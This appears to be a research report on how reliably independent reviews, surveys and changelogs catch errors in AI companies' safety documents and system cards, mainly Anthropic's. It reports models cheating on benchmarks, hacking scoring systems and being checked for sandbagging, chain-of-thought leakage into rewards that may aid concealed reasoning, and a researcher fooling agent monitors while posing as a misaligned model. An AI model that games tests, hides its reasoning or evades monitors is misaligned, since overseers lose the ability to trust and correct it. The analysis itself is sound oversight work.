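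| 2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, safety cases, records of decisions, staff in many roles | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years | The inner workings of all models, training data, all relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

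Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The proposal counts METR's review among the first audits at level 1, where auditors take what the company tells them "largely at face value". That description fits the review's unverified compute estimates and single interview. But METR also read the full, unredacted argument, a form of access the proposal lists under level 2.

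A level 2 audit might have caught the training problem more directly. With samples of the training logs, METR could have looked for pressure on the model's reasoning without waiting for Anthropic to investigate. But the problem might not have appeared in the samples, and someone would still have had to think to look for it. Nobody has measured whether audits at higher levels catch more errors, and the case for them rests largely on experience in other industries.

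That experience also shows that auditors need independence as well as access. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, could examine its client's confidential accounts. But Enron paid it $27 million for consulting as well as $25 million for auditing, and it failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want people who move between auditors and AI companies to wait before working on related audits. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues have an interest in the matter themselves, since three of them work at METR and several others work at organisations that test or certify AI systems.

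Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the sabotage report did not cover. A company's riskiest model may also be one it uses only internally.

METR's next arrangement addressed part of this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote its own assessment instead of commenting on a company's. The companies could decide which of their confidential facts METR published, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and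 made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still kept considerable power. They could redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR pointed this out only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that needing good working relationships affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk.

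Each company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and then left, or what METR had learned about it by then.

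## Claude Opus 4.6: a survey result and a training error under repeated review

In early 2026, METR twice reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model released in early February. Two defects in Anthropic's account of the model came to light that spring. One was a false summary of a staff survey, which METR corrected only in its second review. The other was an error in the model's training, which METR did not find and Anthropic disclosed itself.

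### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to show that its models were below this threshold, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, it made code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees, and admitted in the system card that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

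In the survey, sixteen people judged whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model plan and act) could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Several of the five who answered "likely" or "already possible" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

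The card includes these details, but only near the end. More than 170 pages earlier, Anthropic summarised the result by writing that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding. In the next paragraph, it wrote that some respondents thought the model could already do it with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. An attentive reader could have noticed the tension without special access.

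The survey probably did not determine whether Anthropic could release the model. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a report on the risks from a misaligned model, which it had already promised to do for Opus 4.6.

### The March review

Anthropic published that Sabotage Risk Report on February 10, and METR's official review began the next day. METR had the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a draft on February 25, received a revised report on March 3 and published its findings on March 12.

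METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats the survey as a minor issue. METR wrote that the phrase "0 of 16" "somewhat overstates the results", because five people had first answered otherwise and changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them. METR suspected that the contact might have pressured them, but couldn't judge how much without a fuller description of what had happened.

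METR had found the right passage and asked for the right information, but its correction contained a new mistake. Anthropic's account in the card gave the impression that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, but one had not. METR had no records to check that account against.

### What the survey questions revealed

METR's next review covered one section of a different document, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. There, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and again cited the survey as its main evidence. On March 6, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and the finished review on April 27, which it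 published on May 8.

Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls the statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold "not accurate" and treats it as a significant issue. METR suggested writing that one participant did not directly answer, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

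METR received the follow-up details two days after finishing its March review and six days before publishing it. It is unclear whether METR learned about the missing answer from those details or from a later explanation by Anthropic.

The May review originally raised nine issues, five significant and four minor. Seven of the nine concerned the survey.

| Problem with the survey | What a reader needed to notice it | March review | May review |
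|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic followed up only the five worrying answers | System card | Minor issue | Minor issue |
| Only 16 people took part | System card | General criticism | Minor issue |
| A reassuring answer could mean any chance below 50% | System card | Not raised | Significant issue |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Knowledge of earlier research | Not raised | Significant issue |
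| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Survey questions | Not raised | Minor issue |
| The question specified "modest" scaffolding improvements, but the Risk Report left out "modest" | Survey questions | Not raised | Minor issue |
| One of the five never directly answered | Details of the follow-up | Missed | Significant issue |

The 50% cutoff is a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance that the model could soon replace a researcher was 45% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

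Following up on only the worrying answers can also distort a result, even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of the 16 people misread the question, and two gave answers that were too alarming and two gave answers that were too reassuring. A company that contacts only the people with alarming answers will correct two mistakes and miss the other two. Anthropic had a good reason to ask about answers that seemed inconsistent. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed people hard, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of those conversations.

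Four of the seven problems could be found without confidential information, so access alone doesn't explain why METR found so many more in May. METR also had more time for each page, with more than seven weeks for one section of the Risk Report compared with three weeks for the whole sabotage report. Some outside readers disliked the survey from the start. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's reliance on the survey. But no outside reader could have discovered the missing answer from the card.

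METR's other two objections in May were to the argument itself. Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields without explicitly arguing that AI would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biology. It had also considered only full automation, although AI could still speed up progress dangerously if it ran every experiment while humans chose the direction.

METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in a dangerous field. Since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, a reviewer who reports only whether they agree with the conclusion will hide the flaws.

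Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both reviews, a broader power than METR understood it to have in 2025. It did not use the veto, and METR made only one change for confidentiality, to the wording of a minor issue in March. Anthropic also let METR disclose that the reviews were under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential details but not block a review.

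METR also prepared a second version of the May review that left out two issues, the missing answer and the missing word "modest", because it expected Anthropic to correct them.

### The other findings in March

METR's March review of the original sabotage report listed 23 unresolved issues, of which eight were significant, 15 were minor and none was critical. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. One of its two main objections was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own, which is why the survey mattered.

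The other was that Anthropic's tests might not reveal dangerous goals, because the model could recognise that it was being tested. METR also knew of bad behaviour that those tests had not caught. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it tested the two models slightly differently. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals.

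Some of what METR learned came only from private messages. One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that might encourage power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of tasks. Anthropic's basic human check of those tasks largely reassured METR.

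METR withdrew three further issues entirely because of Anthropic's explanations. Readers of the original report did not have the information in those explanations, so the issues were not quite false alarms.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, leaving 15. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could also cause it. METR had also wanted Anthropic to explain, ideally in testable terms, what abilities sabotage would require. The minor issues included an unexplained assertion that poisoned training data could not easily compete with ordinary data. The complaint about the survey is unchanged in the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that covers the revised text.

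Authors can settle an objection either by improving the argument or by deleting a sentence. METR published both versions of its review and listed the issues it had removed, so readers can see which objections were dropped. METR recommended reading its review of the original report.

### Reasoning that the reward code could see

The training error concerned the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. During reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function scores each attempt at a task (an episode). Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of this program's input so that training doesn't make the reasoning less revealing, the problem that came up with Opus 4 in 2025.

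Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. All the affected episodes involved simulated users who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse.

Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, reported that the reward code could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

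Anthropic did not give separate percentages for the two older models, and it redacted part of the passage to protect intellectual property. If the share for Opus 4.6 was also about 8%, its system card had disclosed less than 1/800 of the affected episodes.

Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at keeping secrets. On SHADE-Arena, the model's success rate at hiding a side task in long stretches of reasoning had risen from about 0% to 3.8%, though other differences between the models could also explain the rise. Anthropic wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes showed a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

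### What reviewers could have seen

Readers of the Opus 4.6 card could have learned of the small error but had no direct evidence of the large one. One possible clue was that Opus 4.6 mentioned its secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time in SHADE-Arena runs, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. A model that had learned to censor its reasoning might show such a drop, but Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 had instead learned from reasoning written by earlier models. The figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, especially since the experiments had methodological problems.

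METR had more information, but it doesn't list training code, training logs or the reward function's inputs among the materials it received for either review. It published the March review almost four weeks before Anthropic disclosed the larger error. METR questioned the right part of the argument, objecting that Anthropic had not directly measured how well Opus 4.6 could reason without writing its thoughts down. The May review came after the disclosure, but it covered automated research rather than hidden reasoning.

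METR raised no issue about the smaller error in March, but it was still worth investigating. A reviewer could have asked how Anthropic found it and whether the same check would have found others. A question of that kind had led Anthropic to a training problem in 2025.

### How many episodes someone would have had to check

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that a simple check, inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received, would probably have revealed the larger error.

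The calculation is the same as for independent reviewers. If a share *f* of all episodes has the fault and someone inspects *n* of them at random,

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fault occurs in 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one faulty episode (1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup>). That chance drops to about 1% if the fault occurs in only 0.01% of episodes (1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>).

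| Episodes inspected | Fault in 8% of episodes | Fault in 0.01% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the last column slightly overstates the chance of finding it.

These figures depend on three assumptions:

1. The inspector picks episodes at random from all of training. Someone who looked only at ordinary coding tasks might never have seen the larger error, because it was confined to three other areas.
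2. The inspector sees the reward function's actual input. A log that shows only what the program was supposed to receive could hide the fault.
3. The inspector recognises the fault whenever it appears. An inspector who notices it half the time still has a 98% chance of catching the 8% error in 100 samples, but one who notices it a tenth of the time has only a 55% chance. If nobody has told the inspector that the reasoning shouldn't be there, the chance may be close to zero.

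Redwood Research makes the last point itself and suspects that miscommunication inside Anthropic may have contributed to the problem. The calculation also uses the percentage for Mythos Preview. But even if the error had affected only 2% of Opus 4.6 episodes, checking 100 samples would have had an 87% chance of revealing it.

Rare faults need a more targeted search. Suppose requests for long reports on misuse made up 0.1% of all episodes, and the smaller error affected 0.01% of all episodes, all within such requests. The error would then affect 10% of those requests, so a random sample of 100 of them would almost certainly include a case. The inspector would have to sample each type of task separately, since nobody would know in advance which type was faulty. Redwood Research also suggests checking the end of training more closely, because it may have a particularly strong influence on the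 model.

A computer could do much of this work. Redwood Research proposes taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning, and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward function probably receives the reasoning as input. Some rewards vary a little by chance, so only larger differences would count as evidence.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable process to prevent such errors would have taken about two weeks. It acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. A representative sample can also be hard to get before a company has trained a model on its new tasks. But the error later affected Mythos Preview, so even a check after Opus 4.6 was trained could have been useful.

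The error doesn't overturn Anthropic's overall conclusion, because the company's risk report did not rely heavily on reading the model's reasoning. Redwood Research acknowledges this and credits Anthropic for disclosing the problem.

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such errors. OpenAI later disclosed that programs scoring some of its recent models during training had access to the models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered this by building an automated detection system. Redwood Research's praise shows how easily well-informed outsiders can be wrong about a training process they can't inspect.

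### Reviewing against a release date

Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 card that its staff tested the model under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software for its own tests, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that teams in this position "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and that a misaligned model could interfere with the tests meant to measure it.

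Anthropic thought this risk was small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That argument is somewhat circular, since the finding may rest partly on tests that the model had helped to debug. Anthropic also cited its general experience with models trained in similar ways, which is less circular evidence.

When Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across its tests of autonomous research, it found faults in the testing software: grading failures, broken task rules and problems with how models submitted their answers. Anthropic judged that these did not affect its overall picture, because it ran each test 30 times, usually reported the best score, and was not relying on the automated tests to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold. Not relying on those tests put even more weight on the survey.

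Outside testers also had little time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test whether Opus 4.6 could help biology experts with dangerous work. Anthropic released the model before the sabotage report was ready, and METR's reviews came even later, so METR could not catch the survey mistake or the training error before the release. The documents don't show that deadlines caused either error.

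Reviewing the model after release gave METR better evidence about it. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. A review before release can't draw on a record of public use, so METR might have judged the same argument less favorably then. METR would also have asked for much more information.

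### Outside reviews later in 2026

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes later work that went beyond documents. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misaligned model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to escape detection. That conclusion depends on models revealing their plans in their reasoning, and the training error could have made them less likely to do so.

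Anthropic's next major risk report, from August 2026, did not automatically get an outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can request one but had not done so when Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came out. The blogger urged the Trust to request a review next time.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that Anthropic has since made plans for METR to independently review several incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during tests.

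## Errors corrected after system cards were published

Anthropic also corrects its system cards after publishing them, and lists the changes in a changelog at the front of the revised PDF. Each correction fixes an error that reviewers didn't catch before release. The changelogs don't include the number of errors they did catch, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch.

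### Fifteen corrections in four cards

The table lists the corrections in the changelogs of four Anthropic system cards from 2026: those for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5), Mythos Preview (April 7) and Opus 4.8 (May 28), and one card for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 9). It leaves out changes that did not correct a mistake in the content, such as new links, a credit to an outside organisation, and fixes to spelling and capitalisation. Anthropic (2026) has since released other models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, whose cards are not in the table.

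| Card | Date | Days after release | What was wrong | Class | Change to a safety conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 6 | 1 | The name of a test, OSWorld-Verified, was incomplete | Presentation | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 10 | 5 | A score on the MMMU-Pro test was 70.7% instead of 70.6% | Presentation | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 10 | 5 | A promise to write risk reports covered "all future models" above a certain level, not just "frontier models" | Presentation | None, but the promise became narrower |
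| Opus 4.6 | Feb 17 | 12 | Undetected cheating made a score on Humanity's Last Exam 0.1 points too high | Source | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Mar 6 | 29 | Undetected cheating made two BrowseComp scores 0.24 points too high | Source | None |
| Mythos Preview | Apr 8 | 1 | Two model names had typos | Presentation | None |
| Mythos Preview | Apr 8 | 1 | A quote attributed to Mythos Preview came from Opus 4.6 | Presentation | None |
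| Mythos Preview | Apr 8 | 1 | Readers could confuse Anthropic's version of a capability index with the public one | Presentation | None |
| Mythos Preview | Apr 8 | 1 | The findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, did not match the latest version of its report | Presentation | None |
| Opus 4.8 | Jun 3 | 6 | A test had an unlimited token budget, not a limit of one million | Presentation | None |
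| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 11 | 2 | The text misdescribed the results in a chart | Presentation | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 11 | 2 | Charts in three sections had "Mythos" instead of "Fable" | Presentation | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 11 | 2 | Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not maximum effort | Presentation | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 25 | 16 | The summary gave alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low" | Presentation | Yes, but only in the summary |
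| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 25 | 16 | The card described a grading change that did not apply to the published BenchCAD scores | Presentation | None |

Thirteen of the 15 were presentation errors and two were source errors. Anthropic made 11 of the corrections within a week of release.

Some of the presentation errors were visible in the published cards, but outside readers had no way to recognise them. Anthropic removed the misattributed quote from the Mythos Preview card, but only someone with the original transcript could have known that another model wrote it. A reader would also have needed the test's settings to notice the wrong token limit in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card.

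The two source errors arose because Opus 4.6 had reached some answers by unintended means, and Anthropic's automated check for cheating missed them. An improved check flagged more cases, including 11 answers in one BrowseComp test, which involves searching the web for obscure facts. When Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. Anthropic also updated its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after this investigation, according to Change Radar's *Anthropic API Changes & Updates*.

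None of the entries corrects a reasoning error or adds important missing information. The cards probably had both problems, since METR found them in Anthropic's risk reports. A company can change a number without revising the argument around it, but correcting a bad inference may require new tests or a weaker conclusion. The entries for Opus 4.6 end on March 6 and don't mention the false summary of the staff survey or the larger training error, which came to light later in other documents.

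Anthropic came closer to correcting a reasoning error in its risk report on Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. The original wording had made the evidence seem broader than it was.

An earlier changelog records a false statement in Anthropic's November 2025 card for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had written that it trained the model on only the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, but it had also used the public test questions. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions with one of scores on semi-private questions, which the model had not trained on.

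### "Low" and "very low"

The most important correction in the table changed a single word. In the version of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card dated June 11, Anthropic (2026) described alignment risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the section on autonomy risks, 13 pages later. Any reader could have found this inconsistency by comparing the two passages. Anthropic's staff had already gone through the card to standardise its spelling, but did not correct the rating until June 25.

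The two ratings mean different things to Anthropic. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk as low rather than very low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Someone who read only the June card's summary would therefore have gotten the wrong rating. The mistake made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was, so the company had no obvious motive for it.

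Anthropic's changelog entry for June 25 seems to give the wrong section number for the corrected description of BenchCAD. It lists section 8.15.4, which covers the methods for tests with several AI agents, but BenchCAD is in section 8.16.4.

### What a short changelog can mean

The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card has five corrections in 319 pages, about one per 64 pages. JPL's inspectors found about one defect per two pages of technical documents. Anthropic's reviewers may have removed nearly all the errors before publication, or later readers may have found only a few of those that remained.

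The number of corrections in a system card's changelog doesn't show how many errors the card had when it was published. Five corrections could mean that readers found half of 10 errors or a tenth of 50. The lower rate is quite possible, since readers of the published heart study found less than 5% of its discrepancies on average.

Companies may also disagree with a complaint or decide not to act on it. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the card placed worrying results beneath reassuring headlines, such as the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. It also noted that outsiders could not reproduce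 several of the strongest benchmark results, and that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

None of these objections appears in the changelog entries up to June 25. Some are about emphasis, which is a matter of judgement, but the missing details are omissions by the usual definition. Simula found similar problems in the other companies' cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than those companies did about contamination and comparisons with competitors.

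Readers can also object to a decision that a card describes accurately. On June 10, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a safeguard that made the model less effective at some AI development work without notifying the user. The next day, Anthropic updated the card to describe a new version of the safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model. The timing suggests that public criticism played a part, but the changelog doesn't give a reason.

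Some changes are hard to trace. *Section 6*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives Opus 4.6's score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad as 42.3%. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary, gives it as 66.2% and mentions corrections on April 14 as well as April 8. Anthropic may have raised the figure on April 14, which would have cut Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 55 percentage points to 31, or one of the summaries may be wrong.

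Automated trackers can help outsiders notice changes, but they raise false alarms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic modified 251 sentences in that card, which was dated June 30, and added a changelog with an entry for July 10. Many of these changes affected only spacing, punctuation or page numbers. In August, ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's GPT-5 card. It withdrew the record in October because the two versions contained the same text and its own software had produced the difference, according to its *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026).

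### Changing scores at OpenAI

OpenAI changed several benchmark figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The announcement was a blog post rather than a system card, but customers and journalists use both to judge a model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traces the changes through archived copies of the post. The table shows the largest changes. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

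| Figure | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a version of ExploitBench, a hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

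Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20 and then fell to 15 as Fable 5.1's reported score changed. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI. For example, it raised two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare test.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and how testers run it. It said it had made fixes so that users could compare models fairly. It was considering changing Sol's hacking score back to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy. Several of OpenAI's research teams calculate scores and send them to a central team, so the settings may not match.

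Vincent Sunn Chen, a benchmark engineer at another company, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what changed in a test when they revise its score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They also found that OpenAI's system card for Astra gave little detail about the hallucination test and omitted the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a change from 4.2% to 2% could be chance.

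Counting logged corrections would be a poor way to rank the two companies. Anthropic logged a 0.1-point change to one of Opus 4.6's scores. A company that changed larger figures without logging them would appear to have made fewer mistakes.

### Honesty charts with the wrong captions

The Mythos Preview card contains two charts whose captions contradict the text. The first shows results from Anthropic's test of whether models reject false premises, such as a question about a theory that doesn't exist. Mythos Preview has the highest figure, 80.0%, in a chart captioned "Dishonesty rate", but the text describes Mythos Preview as the model most likely to push back on a false premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another part of the online summary, treats the figures as honesty rates, with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

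The second chart, two pages later, is captioned "Hallucination rate". It appears to show Mythos Preview inventing information more often than the other models, but according to the text, it has the lowest rate.

A member of the public noticed the first mismatch while reading the card, then uploaded the PDF to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether its charts had any problems. The model listed that chart first and also flagged the other mismatched chart. The reader suspected that Anthropic had only mislabelled the charts but suggested also checking the code and data.

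Both captions are still in the version of the card with the April 8 changelog. jc-aiwiki does not describe the April 14 corrections, so it is unclear whether they fixed the captions. A person or AI system that looks only at the charts with these captions could conclude that Anthropic's most honest model was its least honest.

### What AI models add to a review

Opus 4.6's success with the charts is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of errors the model catches, because nobody counted the other errors in the card. Nobody counted its false alarms either. GPT-4, a much older model, found about half of the planted errors in the test mentioned earlier. The BMJ's reviewers found about a third of the major errors in their test, but the two tests used different papers and errors.

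The Mythos Preview card reports a count of false alarms, but from a review of test transcripts rather than a document. Anthropic was checking for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging and other worrying behaviour, and a researcher checked the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above a set level. Only one showed sandbagging-related behaviour, so 95% of the flags were false alarms as far as sandbagging was concerned.

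The screening still saved a lot of work. If each transcript takes ten minutes to check, 20 take a little over three hours, while all 1,000 take about 167. Some of the false alarms were also worth knowing about. In two of them, the model had hacked the scoring system to get perfect scores. Two others arose partly because Sonnet 4.6 saw only part of a long transcript.

Anthropic does not report checking any of the roughly 980 transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 did not flag, so the number of sandbagging cases it missed is unknown. Finding none in a modest sample would not have ruled out misses. If 3% of the unflagged transcripts (about 29) contained sandbagging, a random sample of 100 would still have a 5% chance of containing none.

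The description of this check also has a discrepancy. Anthropic sorts the 20 flagged cases into groups that add up to 21. One case may belong to two groups, or one of the counts may be wrong. The April 8 changelog doesn't mention the discrepancy. A program or a reader could find such mismatches by adding up every list of numbers in a card, and a human could confirm each one in a minute or two.

AI reviewers may also be biased towards models like themselves. Anthropic already uses its own models as readers, and the Opus 4.8 card and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card each have a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". The Mythos Preview card reports a test in which models rated the safety of another model's behaviour after being told that it was either Claude or a competitor's model. Haiku 4.5 favoured the model it was told was Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so by less than 0.2 points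 on a ten-point scale, and an early version of Mythos Preview showed no clear bias. These results are reassuring about the stronger models, but the test did not measure whether a Claude model would challenge Anthropic's own arguments.

An AI model with only the PDF will miss most source errors, as a human reader would. Automated checks can catch more of them when they examine the underlying records. Anthropic's improved cheating check did this for Opus 4.6, but only after the system card was published.

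## What the cases imply for a review of a 300-page system card

Nobody has measured what share of a system card's defects a review catches, but the experiments and cases support a rough estimate.

| Document | Reviewers | Time | Access | How anyone knew the total | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM program, 6,271 lines | Trained team and moderator | 540 staff hours | Code, approved design, author | Errors in later tests | 72% of major errors |
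| Program of over 4,000 lines | 14 graduate students | 66 staff hours | Code | 45 planted defects | 67% |
| Two software specifications, 24 and 31 pages | Teams of three professionals | Up to 4 hours each per document | Document | Researchers' own inspection | 21%, or 38% with scenarios |
| Railway requirements, 22 pages | Teams of three students | 6 hours each | Document | 99 planted errors | 35% for one team, 78% for nine |
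| Medical papers | Single BMJ reviewers | Nearly 2 hours | Paper | Nine planted major errors | 29% to 33% |
| Published heart study | Single readers | Typically 20 minutes | Paper | 39 discrepancies that anyone had found | 5% |
| Nimrod safety case | QinetiQ | Did not read the reports | Reports, meetings | Two-year inquiry | Apparently none |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, about 60 pages | Small METR team | Ten weeks | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one interview | Unknown | Unknown; at least 23 issues raised |
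| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Small METR team | Three weeks | Unredacted drafts, written answers | Unknown | Unknown; missed a false survey result and a training error |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 319 pages | Anthropic's staff, then the public | Unknown | Staff had internal records, the public only the text | Unknown | Unknown; five errors corrected within 16 days |

### Where the cases agree and differ

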